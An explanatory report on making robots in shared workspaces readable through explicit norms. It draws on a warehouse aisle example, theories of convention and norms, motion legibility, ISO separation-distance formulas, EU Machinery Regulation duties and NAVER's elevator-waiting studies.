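# Explicit norms for robots that share workspaces with people

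## Shared workspaces, norms and the terms for readable behaviour

A shared workspace is a place where robots and people work close enough to get in each other's way. For decades most industrial robots worked behind fences, and many still do. Others now hand parts to workers across assembly benches, or carry totes, linen and post through warehouses, hospitals and offices. Humanoid robots, whose roughly human shape suits them to existing doors, stairs and tools, are starting work in factories. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners had operated in private homes, and Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X were developing robots specifically for places full of people.

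Many of the people who encounter a robot in a shared workspace have no part in running it. Anyone who sees the robot and adjusts to it is an observer, whether a technician with a tablet or a nurse who steps aside in the corridor. Observers need the robot not to hurt them, and they need some idea of what it will do next. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot that limits the force of any contact may still be hard to anticipate. Predictability doesn't guarantee safety either, since people may foresee a robot's every move and still be hit hard.

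One way to make a robot's behaviour easier to anticipate is to give it norms. A norm is a group's shared standard for what an agent must, may or must not do in a kind of situation, whatever its current task.

### A robot and a picker in an aisle

In a hypothetical warehouse, a picker on foot with a trolley fills totes, and a transport robot collects them. The aisles are 1.8 metres wide, enough for the robot and trolley to pass if each keeps to one side. Every aisle ends at a cross-aisle, and the racking hides whatever is coming along it. The picker and robot therefore meet either head-on in an aisle or at a blind junction.

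Roboticists have long known how head-on meetings between robots and people go wrong. In the late 1990s the robots RHINO and MINERVA guided visitors round museums in Bonn and Washington, using software that treated people as moving obstacles that do not react. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) explains that a robot designed this way tends to fail to predict the person and make a surprising move, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two sway from side to side in a "reciprocal dance". Software that does model uncertainty about people can instead produce a "freezing robot", which overestimates how widely everyone might move, finds no path free of collisions, and stops. Nobody gets hurt in either case, but the picker loses a few seconds, perhaps many times a shift.

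Three candidate norms might help:

- Keep right in the aisle.
- Yield to people at blind junctions.
- Never wait in the aisle mouth, the last couple of metres before the cross-aisle.

The robot also follows task rules and safety limits. A task rule fixes how it does one job, such as collecting the tote in bay C, then the one in bay F, and returning by the northern cross-aisle. A safety limit is a bound on speed, force or distance, set by a risk assessment or a standard and often backed by legal duties. For example, the robot might have to stay below 1.2 metres per second and stop when its scanner detects a person within half a metre. It can obey both limits and still keep veering between left and right.

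People who watch a robot work can mistake a task rule for a norm. Suppose the planning software happens to route the robot along the right-hand racks. The robot keeps right for months, and the pickers come to count on it. Then an engineer shortens the routes, and one morning the robot comes down the left. The robot hasn't broken a norm, because the site never had one about keeping right.

"Keep right" is also a convention, a norm that solves a coordination problem in which several solutions would work equally well. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls it arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis treated conventions as equilibria, meaning arrangements in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. When two parties meet in an aisle, suppose each scores 1 for getting past and 0 for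 getting stuck. Both score 1 if they each keep to their own right or each keep to their own left, and both score 0 if one keeps right and the other left, because they block each other. Once everybody keeps right, they have every reason to continue, though nothing about the aisle originally favoured right over left.

At the junction, by contrast, somebody has to wait, each party does better if the other waits, and which one waits may well matter to the site. A robot that waits at the aisle mouth is well placed for its next tote, but everyone else has to squeeze round it. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, makes this kind of conflict the mark of a social norm. On this account, someone who breaks a social norm harms others, while a lone deviant from a widespread convention mostly harms themselves.

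Bicchieri allows that the distinction between conventions and social norms blurs when only two parties are involved. A partner who abandons an agreed signalling code harms the one who kept to it, so the pair may add penalties even though both only wanted to coordinate. A warehouse picker who keeps right and meets a robot coming down the left has a similar complaint. It is therefore reasonable to count conventions on a warehouse floor as norms whose content could just as well have been the opposite.

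Candidate norms can also conflict. The obvious place for a robot to yield at a junction is the mouth of the aisle, but another norm says it must never wait there, so whoever writes the norms has to decide where it should stop instead.

### What people do and what they demand

Watching pickers for a week will show which side they walk on, but not whether they have a norm about it. Bicchieri separates two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough of the relevant group behaves in a certain way. A normative expectation is a belief that enough of the group thinks people ought to behave that way, and may punish those who do not. Conventions require only empirical expectations and a preference for doing as others do, while social norms require both kinds of expectation.

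Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) make the same division in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand that others do so, which makes it a widespread preference, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm.

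In the warehouse, eight pickers in ten might walk on the right because the light is better there. To find out whether they would object to a robot on the left, somebody has to ask them. Prohibitions are even harder to infer from behaviour. Bicchieri notes in *The Grammar of Society* that where a prohibition holds, we usually do not see the prohibited act, and we cannot tell why from its absence alone. If a month of video shows nobody loitering in the aisle mouth, there may be a firm norm against it, or nobody may have had a reason to stop there.

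Most norms that people live by are implicit and work without a written code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of rules about how close to stand to someone while talking. Conventions can also begin without any agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts David Hume's example of two men in a boat who come to row in time without promising each other anything. A new picker learns the local customs in much the same way, helped by disapproving looks from co-workers.

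An explicit norm is stated in words or formal notation so that people can read it and software can check it. Writing a rule down is not enough to make it a norm, however. A "keep right" sign that nobody follows or insists on fails both conditions in Malle, Bello and Scheutz's definition.

### Where the idea of a norm-competent robot came from

The proposal that robots need norms grew out of research on machine morality. In 2014 Brown University published an interview with the psychologist Bertram Malle about a new project on moral competence in robots, led by Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University. Malle said that such competence includes knowing the norms of one's community and being able to guide one's behaviour by them.

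Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, argued that robots acting as collaborators and social partners must have a "norm capacity", the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply social and moral norms. In their account, people learn norms flexibly even though the norms share a general logical format, store them in an organised structure, activate them according to context, and keep updating them.

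Norms depend heavily on context. In early research that Malle and colleagues reported in 2019, people listed what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95 per cent of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. A robot therefore has to recognise where it is before it can select the norms that apply. Malle, Bello and Scheutz judged that the artificial agents of 2019 could not yet recognise the relations between people, roles and actions that define a context. They suggested putting the agent in a limited domain with a short list of contexts, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria. A warehouse fits that description rather well, because its designers can name the aisle, the junction and the aisle mouth in advance and write a norm for each.

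The hope is that explicit norms will make behaviour easier to anticipate. According to Robohub's *teaching robots to behave ethically*, people who know a community's norms become "far more predictable to one another". Applying this observation about people to robots requires a more precise definition of "predictable".

### Predictability and legibility

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to conflate. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects; it maximises P(motion | goal), the probability of the motion given the goal. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently; it maximises P(goal | motion). The inferences go in opposite directions. For example, someone who knows you want coffee expects you to put beans in the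 grinder, while someone who sees you put beans in the grinder infers that you want coffee.

The longer treatment by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, supplies the mathematics. An observer who knows the goal expects the robot to be efficient, that is, to choose the motion with the lowest cost C, where C stands for whatever the observer thinks the robot is economising on. Path length is the simplest choice. The predictability score is exp(−C), so it drops exponentially as the cost rises. An observer who does not know the goal reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

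P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more probable when the motion so far would be an efficient start towards it. The legibility score for a whole movement is the average probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early moments. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) still start from this formula in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*.

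A movement can make a robot's goal clearer while making its path less predictable. In a simple example, two bottles stand 20 centimetres apart on a bench, half a metre in front of the robot's hand, one to the left of centre and one to the right. The robot has to fetch the right-hand bottle. The calculation assigns a penalty of one unit to every 5 centimetres of path, treats the bottles as equally likely at the outset and, for simplicity, counts only the shortest way of completing each movement. If the hand goes straight for the bottle, an observer can give the right-hand bottle a probability of only about 62 per cent after 20 centimetres of forward travel. If the hand first swings out to a point 12 centimetres right of centre at the same depth, the probability there is about 81 per cent. The detour adds 2.4 centimetres to a 51-centimetre reach and cuts the predictability score by nearly two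 fifths.

A colleague who asked for that bottle will find the swing slightly odd, but one who is about to reach for the other bottle will welcome it. With only one bottle on the bench there is no conflict, because the straight reach is both expected and clear.

Dragan and Srinivasa found the same opposition in experiments with novice observers, who watched a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Departing from the expected path helped to convey intent up to a threshold, beyond which it confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. The researchers' planner therefore keeps legible motion within a set distance of predictable motion.

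The main weakness of this approach is that nobody can directly know C, the cost function a given observer expects the robot to minimise. Dragan and Srinivasa list finding it among the open challenges. Pagliarani and colleagues call it restrictive to assume that robot and observer share the same cost function. They would estimate people's expectations from the motions they demonstrate and from when they step in to correct the robot.

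### From goals to norms

Both definitions still apply if a norm replaces the goal. Predictability is how closely the robot's behaviour matches what an observer expects given its known goal or norms. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the robot's intent from its behaviour so far, where intent may include the norm it is following as well as its destination.

The extension matters because the picker seldom knows the goal. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe people and robots on the move as having private objectives, which others cannot see, and public ones, which include keeping to social norms. The bay the robot is heading for is private. The picker's expectation has to average over all the bays it might be:

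P(motion | norm) = Σ P(motion | goal, norm) × P(goal), summed over the possible goals

A norm sharpens this expectation when it requires the same behaviour whatever the robot's goal. A robot with no passing norm might keep close to whichever rack holds its next tote. If half the totes are on each side, the picker can only guess which side the robot will pass on. Under a keep-right norm, the picker knows no more about the robot's destination but can be certain of the passing side, provided the robot follows the norm and the picker knows that it does.

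A picker who has not learned the keep-right norm faces the bottle problem again. Seeing the robot keep right on the way to a tote on the left is evidence of the norm. If a robot with the norm would always do that and a robot without it would do so one time in ten, a single sighting favours the norm by ten to one. Seeing the robot on the right while it heads for a tote on the right is no evidence, because it would be there with or without the norm.

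A robot's behaviour is harder to interpret at junctions. A robot that halts there may be yielding, but Pagliarani and colleagues note that hesitation can also mean caution, replanning or failure. Stopping early and well back, then waiting until the picker has crossed, would look more like yielding than a fault, though this would take longer. Experiments are needed to test whether people read a robot's manoeuvres this way, and researchers have run some in hallways.

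Transparency is broader than either. It means that people can find out what the robot is doing and why, before, during or after the event. The picker might read the norms on a notice before the shift, see a light on the robot that means "yielding", or ask a supervisor afterwards why it blocked the aisle mouth. None of this guarantees predictability. A robot could keep a log that explains every swerve and still surprise everyone who meets it. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want the robot to communicate mainly through its motion, with lights and messages to clarify any motion that remains ambiguous. A robot can also be predictable without being transparent, as when the whole shift knows that it always pauses by the third rack but nobody can find out why.

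## What safety limits and task rules leave undecided

A designer can weigh one norm against another, or against the delay it causes, but cannot weigh safety limits this way. If the warehouse robot must stop when a person is within half a metre, it must stop even when it is late or when stopping leaves it on the wrong side of the aisle. Norms cover only the choices that a robot's safety limits leave open, so the people writing them need to know what those limits require or rule out.

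### Two kinds of limit, and the standards behind them

The main safety standard for industrial robot arms is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who install robots in workplaces. The detailed rules for arms that work near people were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. When ISO (2025) revised Part 2, it added most of that material and stopped using the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that collaboration depends on the application and not on the robot alone. For example, an arm that can safely hand someone a box of tissues may be dangerous when it is holding a hot metal bolt.

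Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition did little more than list the methods of collaboration. The new edition explains how to carry them out and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures where the design permits contact.

Two of those methods matter most here. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before touching them. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, both end up as caps on the robot's speed. Under separation monitoring the cap depends on how far away the person is. Under force limiting it depends on what the robot might hit:

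v_max = F_max / √(k × μ), where μ = (m_r × m_h) / (m_r + m_h)

F_max is the largest permitted contact force for a region of the body, k is that region's stiffness, treated as a spring, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. The formula limits the energy of the collision, ½μv², to what the spring stores at the maximum force, F²/2k. With made-up values of 200 newtons for F_max, 50,000 newtons per metre for k, 8 kilograms for m_r and 2 kilograms for m_h, the robot may move at up to about 0.7 metres per second.

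None of this directly governs the transport robot in the warehouse. ISO 10218-2 excludes the mobility of robots mounted on driverless trucks or mobile platforms, along with workplaces open to the public. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. A robot arm on a wheeled base may need to meet ISO 10218-2 for the arm and ISO 3691-4 for the base.

### Working out a protective distance

Separation monitoring rests on a sum called the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the version in ISO/TS 15066:

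S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Part of the sum | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h: the person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
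| S_r: the robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s: the robot's travel while it brakes | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| C, Z_d, Z_r: margins for late detection and for errors in locating the person and the robot | assumed | 0.20 m |
| S_p: protective separation distance | | 1.09 m |

The braking term is halved because an arm that slows steadily averages half its initial speed. If the person keeps walking, they end up 20 centimetres from the arm, or closer if the margins were needed.

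According to Hartmann and colleagues, the distance formulas have moved into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. The annex is normative, meaning that anyone claiming to comply with the standard has to follow it. Researchers still tend to cite the older document, ISO/TS 15066. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), for example, uses the same six terms and credits them to that document. An integrator setting up a real cell should work from Annex L and measured stopping times.

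The distance in the example depends on how fast the person is assumed to approach and how long the robot takes to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) takes its approach speeds from another standard, ISO 13855, which gives 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand. Using the higher speed increases the distance from 1.09 to 1.25 metres. A humanoid's stopping time also varies with how it is balancing and where it is in its stride, so the researchers could only plan around the longest time they had measured.

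The inputs used to calculate the required distance also change as a robot ages, heats up or carries a heavier load. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a slower reaction, weaker braking and less certain sensing raise the required distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A robot 2 metres from a person would go from compliant to 0.86 metres too close, with no difference that anyone nearby could see.

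### Many ways to be safe

The rule requires the actual distance to be at least S_p, and many behaviours satisfy it. Suppose a worker walks up to a bench to take a finished part while the arm is busy there. The arm could work at full speed until the worker is 1.09 metres away and then stop. It could slow to half speed well in advance. With the same brakes, it would then need only 0.69 metres and could carry on working for longer. It could also move round to the far side of the bench, or fold up until the worker has gone.

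Engineers have built controllers with similarly varied responses:

- *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an arm that starts to slow when someone enters an outer "warning field". Its speed falls in a straight line with distance until it stops at the edge of an inner "protective field".
- The controller in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* looks for a different path.
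- *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) replaces a cap based on the current distance with a forecast of how close the two would come during the whole stopping movement.
- In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, simulated springs and dampers push the arm away from a person's hand, and push harder when the hand approaches fast. This one needs careful tuning to respect the distance.

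A worker who has learned to read one of these arms could easily misjudge another, and even a single arm may have no fixed boundary to learn. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that surrounds each link of the arm with an invisible sphere that grows as the arm speeds up and shrinks as it slows. This is a sensible way to avoid needless stops, and production took only 11 per cent longer than it would have with no safety interventions. But the worker at the bench still can't tell from the spheres whether to reach for the part now or wait.

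The transport robot has just as much freedom. Within both of its limits, it could follow a picker the length of an aisle at 1.1 metres per second, 60 centimetres behind them. It could pass the picker on either side, or wait at the entrance to the aisle with a tote on board.

The robot's task rules don't help much either, because they fix the order of its pickups but not who goes first when it meets a picker on the way. An engineer could add an instruction for that encounter, but it would cover only one job.

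Stricter limits would make the robot somewhat more predictable. If it stopped whenever anybody came within five metres, pickers would soon learn to expect that. But it would also stop in front of them several times an hour, and they would still have to work out how to get it to move.

That last problem arises with any protective stop, which is a stop that the safety system triggers to prevent harm. For example, the picker and the robot may reach a blind junction at the same time, detect each other and stop. The picker may or may not take the robot's pause as an invitation to cross. If the picker steps back to let the robot through, the robot's safety zone clears and it may start moving again. If the picker then changes their mind and steps forward, the robot stops again. Neither has crossed the junction, even though the safety system has worked correctly each time.

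The safety stop depends only on whether somebody is too close, so it doesn't determine who should go next. A norm such as "yield to people at blind junctions" does, provided it also specifies how long the robot waits. Experiments are needed to find out how often workers get stuck like this, since the distance calculation can't show it.

### What European law requires robots to communicate

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers selling robots in Europe will have a legal duty that goes beyond avoiding collisions. The duty comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive of 2006. Section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, which lists essential health and safety requirements, comes closest to requiring a readable robot. It requires certain machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through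 words, gestures or movement. Each must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".

This provision applies only "where relevant", and only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation's lists of definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term presumably covers a robot that goes on learning in the warehouse and excludes one that follows a hand-written route planner, but one could argue either way about a robot whose neural network the manufacturer trained and then froze.

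The third limit is the word "operators". Under the requirement, the robot should respond to "people" but communicate its plans to "operators". Annex III defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, and uses "exposed person" for anyone in a danger zone. A picker who merely shares an aisle with the robot may therefore be entitled to an appropriate response but not an explanation. A picker who loads totes onto the robot more plausibly counts as an operator. The standards use the word more broadly. ISO describes the people allowed into an industrial workplace, all working adults, as operators.

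Section 1.3.7 of the annex is more useful to bystanders. It requires manufacturers to prevent contact risks, and psychological stress caused by interacting with the machine, in ways suited to how people and machines share the space. It expressly includes people who work in the same space without collaborating with the machine. Someone could reasonably argue that an unpredictable robot is stressful to work beside, so the manufacturer must address that stress. The section doesn't specify how, and clear communication is only one possible way.

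Section 1.2.1, on control, limits how anyone may introduce or revise a robot's norms. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Switching the passing side from right to left might be harmless in one building, but in another it might send the robot past a fire door that opens into the aisle. A site therefore needs to check the safety consequences of a new norm before loading it.

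The same section requires software-based safety systems in these machines to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The records exist solely so that a national authority can check compliance after making a reasoned request. They need not include the reasons for ordinary choices, such as why the robot passed on the left, and the picker has no right under this section to see them.

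Autonomous mobile machines must also, where relevant, have a function that informs a remote supervisor of their operation and movement and alerts the supervisor to danger. They must either work inside a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Here again, information about what the robot is doing goes to the supervisor rather than to the person in the aisle.

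Industry groups asked to delay parts of the Regulation in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), warning that people might interpret the new requirements in different ways. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that they wanted at least 24 more months for the provisions on AI. They did not get the extension, and according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a law simplifying the EU's AI rules, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the January date. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

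Those additions may not cover much of the software that makes a robot follow norms. They will concern AI that serves as a safety component, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that AI intended solely for convenience, automation or efficient service doesn't count as one. Software that makes a robot yield at blind junctions to prevent collisions would probably be covered, but software that keeps it to the right so that traffic flows smoothly probably wouldn't. The provider's stated purpose matters a great deal, so a manufacturer should state clearly which norms are for safety and which are only for coordination.

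The United States relies more on voluntary standards. Federal workplace-safety law has no regulation specific to robots, though employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The industry adopts ISO 10218 as the national standard R15.06, and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported that work was under way to adopt the 2025 edition. Federal law has no counterpart to the European duty to communicate planned actions. A warehouse in Ohio that wants its robots to signal their next actions to pickers must require this in its purchase contract or site rules. A warehouse in Rotterdam may have to do the same for pickers who aren't operators.

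## Deciding where a norm is needed and whose norm to use

Safety limits and task rules still let a robot behave in many different ways when it encounters people, so a site must either choose one as a norm or leave the robot's behavior to chance. But someone has to write the norm, staff have to learn it, and the robot will sometimes take a slower route to follow it. A site should adopt a norm only where its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

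### Why a norm can help where a task rule cannot

The argument for norms depends on the assumption that people near a robot have to act before they can see its plan. If a norm applies whatever job the robot is doing, they can predict part of its behaviour without seeing the plan. A task rule helps only people who know which job the robot is doing and how an engineer has set it up.

People only sometimes have to act before they can see the robot's plan. Suppose the picker and the robot approach each other at 1 metre per second each. The picker has six seconds to watch which way the robot goes if they first see each other 12 metres apart, but only one second if they first see each other 2 metres apart at a blind junction. A robot can also display its plan, for example by projecting its path onto the floor, but people still have to be where they can see the display. The argument for a norm is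 therefore strongest where people get little warning.

How much a norm narrows the robot's behaviour depends on its wording. "Be considerate" rules out almost nothing, while "keep right" rules out one of two sides. Exceptions can undo much of this narrowing, particularly when they depend on the robot's job. If the robot keeps right "unless it is carrying an urgent order", the picker again has to guess what it is carrying to predict which side it will take.

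Consistent behaviour also does not help people who expect something else. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022), a robot that met people in a narrow passage chose a side and stayed on it. Some participants took the same side and tried to get the robot to move over. The robot stopped in front of them and left them to move. They seem to have expected it to give way, as another person might. A norm's value therefore depends largely on how many people know it and trust the robot to follow it.

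### What keeping right saves in the aisle

Suppose the warehouse robot meets pickers head-on 60 times a shift. Sometimes both parties go for the same side of the aisle, and each such clash costs the picker 4 seconds. Let p be the probability that the picker keeps right and q the probability that the robot does. They clash when one keeps right and the other keeps left:

P(clash) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

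If the picker and the robot each choose a side independently and at random, p and q are both 0.5, and so is the probability of a clash. Thirty clashes at 4 seconds each add up to 120 seconds a shift. The pickers can't reduce this by themselves, because when q is 0.5 the probability of a clash is 0.5 whatever p is. Even if every picker keeps right, a robot that chooses at random will get in their way half the time.

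If the robot always follows a keep-right norm, q equals 1 and the probability of a clash falls to 1 − p. If 90 per cent of the pickers rely on the norm and the others always walk on the left, six of 60 encounters end in a clash and the total delay is 24 seconds. If the others choose a side at random, the delay falls to 12 seconds.

A robot could do as well without any norm. Suppose it watches the approaching picker, works out which side they have chosen, and takes the other. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it also has six clashes in 60. Its advantages are that nobody has to learn anything and that it treats visitors the same as veterans.

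Reading a picker's movements works only if the robot has time to observe them. Suppose 20 of the 60 encounters happen at blind corners, where the picker turns into the aisle just as the robot arrives. The robot then has to guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. If pickers and robots follow the norm, each is already keeping to its own right-hand side before the other comes into view.

| Arrangement | All 60 encounters in view | 20 of the 60 at blind corners |
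|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 30 clashes, 120 s | 30 clashes, 120 s |
| Robot always keeps right; 90% of pickers rely on it | 6 clashes, 24 s | 6 clashes, 24 s |
| Robot reads the picker's side, 90% correct when in view | 6 clashes, 24 s | 14 clashes, 56 s |

The robot can combine the two by keeping right unless it sees somebody coming down the left, but it should leave its side only on strong evidence, such as a picker who is already walking close against the left-hand racks. Before the robot looks, the odds are nine to one that the picker will keep right. A "left" reading from a sensor that is correct nine times in ten shifts the odds by a factor of nine the other way, which makes them even. Swerving on that reading alone gains the robot nothing on average, and each mistaken swerve gives a picker a reason to stop relying on the norm.

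These figures are made up, and a site should substitute its own counts. Judging by them, though, the time saved will often be modest. The norm saves pickers 96 seconds per robot per shift, or 32 minutes across a fleet of 20 robots. But it also slows the robots. If each makes 300 trips a shift along the aisles, and half of those take a second longer because the robot has to cross over to reach a tote on the left, each robot loses 150 seconds. The norm is worthwhile only if a second of a picker's time is worth more than about 1.6 seconds of a robot's. It probably is, but the site can't assume so for every aisle.

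### Which encounters deserve a norm

A norm is most useful when the same people meet the robot repeatedly. *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, by Colombino, Gallo and colleagues at NAVER LABS Europe, contrasts hotels with offices, using the example of robots that say aloud that they are about to enter a lift and where they will stand. A hotel guest who meets such a robot once may not mind, but office staff who meet it every day would soon find the announcements tiresome. A norm works better in the office because staff can learn it within days, whereas the hotel guest has no chance to learn it.

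A norm also helps where several solutions would work equally well, as with the passing side, because the robot's planner then has no basis for choosing the one people expect. If one solution is plainly best, people will probably expect it without a norm, as they would expect a robot in a dead-end aisle to come back out the way it went in.

The case for a norm is stronger where visibility is poor, as at the blind corners in the calculation above, and where the stakes are unequal. A picker who has to halt a heavily loaded trolley loses more than a robot that pauses, and a planner that counts only the robot's own travel time will ignore the difference. The same few people may have to make these stops all day. Warehouse staff also have less choice about being around robots than other people do. *But where are you going?*, Amazon's research on mobile robots in industry, points out that participants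 in laboratory studies can usually leave and that people in public places can walk away from a robot they dislike.

A norm is even more valuable when a site has many robots or many newcomers. Without one, pickers at a site that buys robots from three manufacturers may have to learn three sets of robot behaviors. Commonly accepted rules also reduce the need for robots to communicate with one another, as Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) note in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*. They cite work by Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, who used traffic rules so that small mobile robots would not need constant negotiation or central control.

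Newcomers have the most to gain from a written norm but are the least likely to know it. If a busy season brings in agency staff and only 60 per cent of pickers rely on the keep-right norm, the time lost in the example could rise from 24 seconds to 96. Most of the norm's benefit then depends on what new staff learn on their first morning.

Sometimes the site should remove the encounter instead of setting a norm for it. One-way aisles need no rule about which side to pass on, and a mirror can improve visibility at a blind junction. The NAVER robots use their own lifts and lanes where they can. A norm is also a poor choice if the robot's safety system will keep interrupting it. *But where are you going?* reports that a triggered safety system typically causes an emergency stop, which overrides even carefully planned motion. If the warehouse robot has to stop whenever it detects someone within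 50 centimetres, a norm of passing people at 40 centimetres will cause it to stop and block the aisle.

On these tests, "keep right" and "yield to people at blind junctions" both look worthwhile in the warehouse. Whether "never wait in the aisle mouth" is worthwhile depends more on the traffic. If only one picker an hour uses a cross-aisle, the robot might as well wait at its mouth.

### Human customs and machine-like norms

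A site that has decided to have a norm can copy what people already do or invent something for the robot. NAVER LABS Europe has explored this choice for several years by studying how a delivery robot should share a lift. NAVER already runs delivery robots in its "1784" building in South Korea, according to NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*.

Colombino and colleagues began by filming people in the lift lobby of one of the company's laboratories, and analysed about 16 hours of video. They found that people generally followed a principle of first come, first served, but only weakly. People drifted towards the middle of the lobby rather than forming proper queues, and took up a position only when the lights showed which lift was coming next. The lights were sometimes wrong, and people then crossed the lobby to another door and had to negotiate their places again.

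A robot that copied this behaviour would have to track posture, gaze and distance, and interpret them as the situation changed. Colombino and colleagues doubted that imitation would be best even if computer vision could do all that. They worried that it would create an illusion of social competence. If a robot behaves like a considerate person in easy cases, people are encouraged to assume that it understands hard ones, and the interaction breaks down when it doesn't. Robot perception has improved since then, which weakens the technical objection but not the concern about this illusion. *Considerations about social norms compliance in a shared elevator scenario* (Gallo, Shreepriya and colleagues, 2021) instead proposed behaviour that is "machine-like yet human-friendly".

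In *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators*, Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) then tried out the idea in a bodystorming session, in which designers physically act out a situation, and followed it with an online study. Participants applied different standards to robots and people over personal space and priority, and they preferred the machine-like behaviours. The researchers called this evaluation preliminary. The online participants were not late for a meeting with a robot in their way, so their preferences may differ in a real elevator.

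The next study, *Investigating the integration of human-like and machine-like robot behaviors* (Gallo, Bioche and colleagues, 2023), put people in front of a real robot. It used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that appears to act by itself. According to NAVER LABS Europe, participants valued fixed waiting places because they were visible and predictable. But a robot can't use a fixed place when something is blocking it, such as a parked trolley, and participants also wanted the robot to adapt when circumstances changed. They wanted it to signal what it was about to do in good time, especially if it was going to go first.

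NAVER's later work was more flexible. *Robots Waiting for the Elevator* (Racca, Willamowski and colleagues, 2025) lists norms for a waiting robot, including respecting personal space, not standing behind people, not blocking the buttons, and waiting as far from the lift as the furthest person. Some of the norms conflict. For example, a robot shouldn't stand in front of the doors, but it should wait where it can see inside. If the robot must satisfy every norm, it may find nowhere to stand. If it averages them, it may choose a spot that satisfies most of them but badly breaks one.

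The researchers turned the norms into maps, each of which scores areas of the floor by how well they satisfy a norm. A small neural network with about 27,000 parameters uses the maps to mark where the robot could acceptably wait. To train it, the team generated 125 artificial lobby scenes, and experts marked suitable areas for a robot that planned to yield and for one that planned to go first. Each annotation took about two minutes, so making two for every scene would take a little over eight hours. Racca and colleagues found that the maps improved the network's performance and helped it cope with real scenes.

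The measure of success was how closely the network's areas overlapped with the experts'. A network could score well and still be hard for people in the lobby to predict, since they can't see the maps and the acceptable area moves whenever somebody else moves. When NAVER tried the approach on a real robot, people could often tell from its position and motion whether it planned to yield. Its position did not always make clear that it was claiming priority, and NAVER has developed gestures for both yielding and claiming priority. People also tended to treat small turns and safety pauses as deliberate, and sometimes took priority back as a result.

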